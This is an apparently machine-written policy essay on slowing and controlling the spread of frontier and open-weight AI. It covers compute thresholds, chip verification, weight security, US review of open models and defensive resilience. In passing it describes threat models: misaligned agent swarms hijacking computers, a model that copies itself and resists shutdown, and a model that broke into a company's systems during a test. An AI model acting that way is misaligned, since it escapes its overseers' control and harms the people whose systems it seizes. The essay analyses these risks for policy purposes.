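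*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) adds a proposal to prevent full recursive self-improvement by law. After training a leading model, a company would have to wait before using it to help build the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Amodei proposes a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait and delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

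In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) finds a 14-day wait absurdly short. He supposes that six more generations of Claude would follow once self-improvement takes off. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days. Under the proposed law, the six waits would total 360 to 540 days, roughly the extra year or more that Amodei wants. The real slowdown would be smaller in both cases, because researchers could keep working with the previous model during each wait.

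A delay of 12 to 18 months is longer than any recent estimate of the lead over Chinese open-weight models. Under Amodei's rule, American companies couldn't accept it unless China slowed down too. This is why Amodei combines a speed limit at home with strict export controls, and why Rhodium Group describes the combination as a case for the toughest possible controls. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that the American advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions, and supports three bills that Amodei recommends for restraining China.

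In Gan's model, diffusion brings the follower closer when the leader slows down, so the plan uses up lead time that the leader could need to react to whatever comes next. Slowing down may still be worthwhile, since a lead has no value to a company that loses control of its own models.

In September Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents might be able to take over the internet by hijacking vast numbers of computers. If he is right, and open-weight models stay six to seven months behind in hacking, anyone, including terrorists and criminals, could download a model of similar ability at some point between about September 2027 and April 2028, though running a large swarm would still take many chips. A speed limit on the leaders could delay both the first appearance of this ability and its spread, while chip controls on China could delay only its spread.

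## Which controls still work when capability is cheap to copy?

The nuclear controls that inspired compute-based nonproliferation have delayed the spread of nuclear weapons by far more than a few months. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. Only ten countries have ever built them, and nine have them now, because South Africa gave up its six bombs around 1990.

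### Why nuclear weapons spread slowly

The material is the hardest part of a nuclear bomb to get. Less than one per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind that sustains a chain reaction, while a weapon usually needs about 90 per cent. A country needs thousands of centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at high speed, to concentrate it, and few companies make the parts. Each bomb also needs its own supply of uranium, so a state with enough for one can't make a second by copying the first.

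Inspectors can keep track of nuclear material because it is so scarce, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) outlines how. The International Atomic Energy Agency keeps accounts of a country's material, checks them with seals, cameras and visits, and can report violations to the UN Security Council.

Along with these controls, a treaty and American security guarantees helped limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most countries renounced the bomb in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament. Japan and West Germany could probably have built a bomb, but they relied on American protection.

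The controls also leaked. A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, copied centrifuge designs while working in the Netherlands in the 1970s and used them in Pakistan's bomb programme. His network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya, and operated for more than a decade before Western governments broke it up. Libya also bought a bomb design. But in October 2003 those governments seized a shipload of centrifuge parts bound for Libya, and when Libya abandoned its programme that December, it had still produced no enriched uranium. The drawings were easier to get than the thousands of machines Libya also needed, and ordering those machines gave intelligence agencies something to intercept.

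### Encryption or centrifuges?

Vinicius Santana Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that model weights resemble encryption software more than centrifuges. Export controls work reasonably well on objects officials can trace but much less well on software. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of strong encryption. Programmers put the code online anyway, and one group printed it as a book, which the rules didn't cover. By 2000 the government had dropped most of the restrictions.

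The comparison with encryption software fits the weights but not the hardware that runs them. An encryption program works on any computer, while a model the size of Kimi K3 needs about 24 H100 chips. Like centrifuges, those chips are physical machines for making something dangerous. But a centrifuge hall makes enough uranium for a certain number of bombs, while a training cluster makes a file that any number of people can use. Counting chips can therefore limit who produces a leading model and how many copies someone runs, but it can't stop people from sharing the weights.

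Gomes concludes that governments should concentrate on hardware, but accepts that limits on access can reduce some risks. He also supports safety tests before release and legal liability for companies that distribute weights commercially. Gomes objects to restricting weights without offering a supervised alternative, because this may push users towards channels that nobody monitors. Many governments have few alternatives to downloading. Gomes cites research that found public cloud data centres in only 39 countries, with GPUs available in 30 of them. Other countries can download a model to get an AI system that no foreign company can switch off.

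The evidence that restrictions push people underground is weaker. One of the main examples is a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. That network evaded controls on hardware, and Gomes wants more control over hardware.

### Before and after a dangerous model exists

The same smuggled chips illustrate an argument by Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of advanced AI. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) estimates that training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while running it takes only a few. At $30,000 each, $160 million buys about 5,300 chips, too few for the training run but enough to run more than 200 copies of Kimi K3. Inspectors can prevent a dangerous model from being trained by watching only very large clusters, but once it exists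 they have to watch groups of a few dozen chips. A million chips that would fill ten of the largest sites could be spread over 40,000 small ones.

Barnett lists fifteen developments that could cost governments the ability to restrain AI, and rates five of them almost impossible to reverse.

- Continued algorithmic progress: researchers can't unlearn a more efficient training method. If a single consumer graphics card could train a dangerous model, controls on compute would no longer work.
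- New paradigms and inference scaling: a new kind of AI might need far less training, or existing models might become dangerous simply by reasoning for longer. Reasoning at great length may still take a large cluster, which inspectors could watch.
- Development of a catastrophically dangerous model: its owner can't prove that it has deleted every copy. Training leaves copies of the weights on many chips and in many saved versions, and the largest open models take up only about a terabyte.
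- Release of such a model: thousands of people may download it, and many could run it on clusters too small for anyone to monitor.
- Release of a model that can survive on its own: it could copy itself to new servers and resist attempts to shut it down. Barnett cites a RAND report that considers disabling the internet or using electromagnetic pulses against such a system, and warns that even these measures might fail.

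Barnett considers the other ten easier to undo. Governments could in principle collect scattered chips, though with difficulty, or persuade a rival that had refused inspections to accept them.

The ratings are Barnett's own judgements, and nobody knows exactly when any of these developments would pass the point of no return. Barnett treats that uncertainty as a reason to act early. The uncertainty also makes the advice hard to follow, because the definition of "catastrophically dangerous" includes any model that could substantially help develop a more dangerous one, and AI companies already use their models to build the next generation. On a strict reading, the easy period could already be over, although Barnett's plan assumes that today's models are safe enough to keep running.

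The argument is strongest for abilities that nobody has yet. Once open-weight models have an ability, the remaining controls can only limit how much people use it or how much harm they do with it.

| Control | What it can delay | Whom it affects most | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training threshold | The next leading model, if crossing the line is illegal; otherwise it only triggers tests | Developers with large data centres | Low for tests, very high for a ban |
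| Chip-level verification | Undeclared training runs, probably not before the 2030s | States and large companies | New chips, and a switch that governments could abuse |
| Protection of weights | Direct copying of the best closed models | Criminals and smaller states | Slower work inside the laboratory |
| Review before open release | Public access to a new dangerous skill | Amateurs and small groups | Fewer useful open models |
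| Early access for defenders | Nothing, but it allows repairs before an attack | The defenders who get it | Everyone else waits |
| Resilience | Nothing, but it reduces the damage | Everyone | Money and years of work |

### Training thresholds

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that thresholds such as the EU's 10²⁵ operations are likely to fail because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and keeps changing. Small models come to outperform larger ones, and developers can improve a finished model in ways that add little to its total training compute.

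In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler agree that compute is a crude measure of risk but defend it as an initial filter. A developer can easily calculate how much compute a model will use before training starts, and a high threshold affects only a few companies. Regulators can then test the models above the threshold and base any further requirements on the results.

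Hooker's criticism is a stronger objection to a ban than to a filter, but a filter still needs a cutoff. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the EU's threshold to 10²⁶, since leading developers' training compute doubles about every six months and more models will exceed the current one. Raising it would leave more dangerous models below the threshold. An ability that first takes 10²⁶ operations will take about 10²⁵ after one year if the requirement falls tenfold a year, or after about two years if it falls threefold. A threshold is therefore useful for catching a new ability at the few companies that reach it first. It would probably have missed the jump in GLM-5.3's hacking ability, which didn't require a new base model.

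### Verification on the chip

Ansari reviews twenty hardware methods for checking the compute figures that developers report, and finds that the methods a treaty would need most are the least developed.

Some of the simpler ways to monitor computing use already exist. Cloud companies' billing records show who used how many chips and for how long. Software can also recognise AI training from a cluster's power use and network traffic, and did so with 95 per cent accuracy in one set of tests. But nobody has systematically tested it against people trying to disguise their work.

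Counting operations on the chip itself would be harder to fool. One design scatters 10,000 small security blocks across a chip, each of which stops working when a paid-up or licensed allowance runs out. Each block would need up to 40,000 transistors, so together they would use at most half a per cent of the transistors on an H100. But Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have the feature. If work began in January 2027, the system would be ready between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. Even if the compute needed for a given ability falls only threefold a year, today's abilities would need about a four-hundredth as much by mid-2032. The meters would therefore do almost nothing to control the abilities of 2026's leading models, though they would help to police the leading models of the 2030s.

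Gomes proposes starting with three rules: chips would log large training runs, the most capable models would run only on approved machines, and chips that failed to check in regularly would lose some functions. Older chips would stay outside the system for years. Gomes compares this to the phase-out of ozone-destroying chemicals, which also allowed a long transition. But the ozone layer could recover while some old refrigerators were still running, whereas one old cluster is enough to run a downloaded model.

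Gomes acknowledges that even allies might refuse to buy chips that a government can disable remotely, and that a government could use this power against critics or commercial rivals. The proposed safeguard would require several parties to approve any shutdown, as some nuclear weapons need codes from more than one person.

### Protecting the weights

Laboratories can protect their weights without waiting for new chips, partly because the files are large. Sending one terabyte over a one-gigabit connection takes a little over two hours. If a laboratory limited outgoing traffic to a hundredth of that speed, it could still send its customers plenty of text, but a thief would need nine days to copy the file and might be noticed. The thief could shorten this by compressing the weights first, and an employee might carry them out on a drive. Barnett points out that a developer could extract weights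 from secure hardware far more easily than an outsider could.

Good security can probably stop criminals and most smaller states, but Hendrycks and colleagues think it can't stop a superpower. It also doesn't prevent distillation or stop developers from publishing their own models, and it becomes less useful as open-weight models catch up. If anyone can download a model with similar hacking ability six or seven months later, secrecy only delays people who would settle for that model by about that long. Secrecy gains more when it protects a training method, or a model that would help a rival build its successor.

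### The review that leaves out open models

Once a developer publishes a model, it can no longer keep that model from the public. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) look for a middle course between open and closed AI in *Beyond the Binary*. A review before release could be one. Users can remove a published model's safeguards, so the review would have to test what the model can do without them, and the developer would publish only if the result was acceptable.

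American policy instead reviews closed models and exempts open ones. The January 2025 rule on exports of weights already exempted published models, as a LessWrong essay also called *The Open-Weight Paradox* points out. In June 2026, Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set up a voluntary review. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models it covers, using secret tests of hacking ability. Developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The order rules out using this process to create compulsory licences.

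Ten days later, the Commerce Department used its power over closed models to require Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreigner access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, explains that Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it disabled both models worldwide. They stayed offline for 18 days, according to the R Street Institute's *Model Panic*. Zhipu released GLM-5.2 on the second of those days, and American officials had no way to switch it off.

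On 24 July, 32 companies and industry groups, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI, asked the US government not to restrict open-weight models prematurely. *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that they acknowledged "real and distinct risks", including the developer's loss of control, but argued that defenders need models as good as the attackers'. On 4 August, White House advisers told AI companies that open-weight models would stay outside the government's frontier model tests for now (高, 2026, *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*). The government did not publish the framework for the tests. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) says the exemption covers models made by American companies.

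*US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) supports open models but calls it indefensible to exempt them from the review. Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got into an outside company's systems during a test, and Meta plans to publish the weights of version 1.2. Under the exemption, version 1.2 would get less scrutiny than 1.1, even though Meta can't withdraw weights after publishing them, as it can a closed model.

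Mark MacCarthy also argues that a ban on dangerous models would have some effect. Most people get their models from a few websites and cloud companies, which the government can order to remove a model. A determined attacker would still find a copy, just as criminals still find guns where guns are illegal. The size of the leading models strengthens this argument, because few people own 24 H100s and the rest have to rent them. A ban would therefore mostly hinder amateurs, who gain most from publication in Commey's model, and would do little to hinder a foreign intelligence service.

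An American review has a bigger gap, since most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese. Just Security warns that shutting down American open releases would probably not slow China and would shift the world's users to Chinese models. MacCarthy proposes requiring safety testing for any model sold in the United States and using that requirement as leverage in talks with China. The requirement might influence Chinese companies that want American customers. One of the most effective restrictions could come from the Chinese government, which has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models. Its reasons may be commercial or strategic, but the limits would still deny terrorists access to the next Chinese model.

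Congress has been more worried about American dependence on Chinese models than about open release in general. In September it advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). The executive branch kept its options open. Lawfare quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent saying that sanctions were "on the table", but Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*, found that by mid-October the government had not blacklisted any Chinese open-weight developer over distillation. (Zhipu was already on the Entity List.)

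A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party followed on 20 November. Its twelve recommendations, which Smalley (2026) summarises in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, include an American open-weight programme and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. These measures might help protect American systems from hidden flaws in Chinese models, but they wouldn't stop a criminal from getting a Chinese model. Dille (2026), in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*, reports that on 2 December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, was still urging Congress to preserve access to open-weight models.

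### A head start for defenders

If a capability is going to spread, the people defending against it can at least get it first. Anthropic tried this with Project Glasswing, its restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview in April. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours open-source development, argues that the restriction failed within weeks. Two security firms, Vidoc and Aisle, got comparable results on the same programs by running older open-weight models in parallel.

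That is some evidence that many weak models can replace one strong one, but a flaw is easier to find once someone has announced which program contains it. Turning flaws into working attacks is a separate skill, and Kimi K3 was still far behind the best closed models at it in the Chrome tests three months later. The restriction may therefore have held better than R Street suggests.

A head start also has to be long enough. Executive Order 14409 doesn't set how long trusted partners have exclusive access to a model. By Commey's formula, with a 30-day head start, defenders who need 4.8 months on average would finish in time in about 18 per cent of cases, and those who need two years in about 4 per cent. The order also provides for a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for flaws and the distribution of fixes, and for better access to defensive tools for rural hospitals, community banks and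 local utilities. For these organisations, help with installing the fixes may be more useful than early access to the model that found the flaws.

### Resilience

Better defences don't depend on knowing who has a model or where it came from. In late September and early October, attackers broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. The House committees cite public reports that the attackers used a Chinese open-source hacking tool with a DeepSeek model. Nobody could have recalled that model, and a new chip rule would have come too late. The attackers might also have succeeded without AI, and in either case the banks' own security was the remaining defence.

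Resilience costs more than controls that apply only to a few large companies, because thousands of organisations have to change old systems and keep them up to date. The executive order provides no new money for this and leaves the budget office to find out whether existing grant programmes have any to spare.

The value of resilience also depends on the threat. A software company can write a fix in days, and once everyone has installed it, the attack stops working no matter how many people have the model. Vaccines can take years to develop, and then have to be given in person. A short delay combined with fast repairs may therefore be enough for hacking, but strict review before release makes more sense for pathogens, despite its drawbacks, because publication and epidemics are both hard to reverse.
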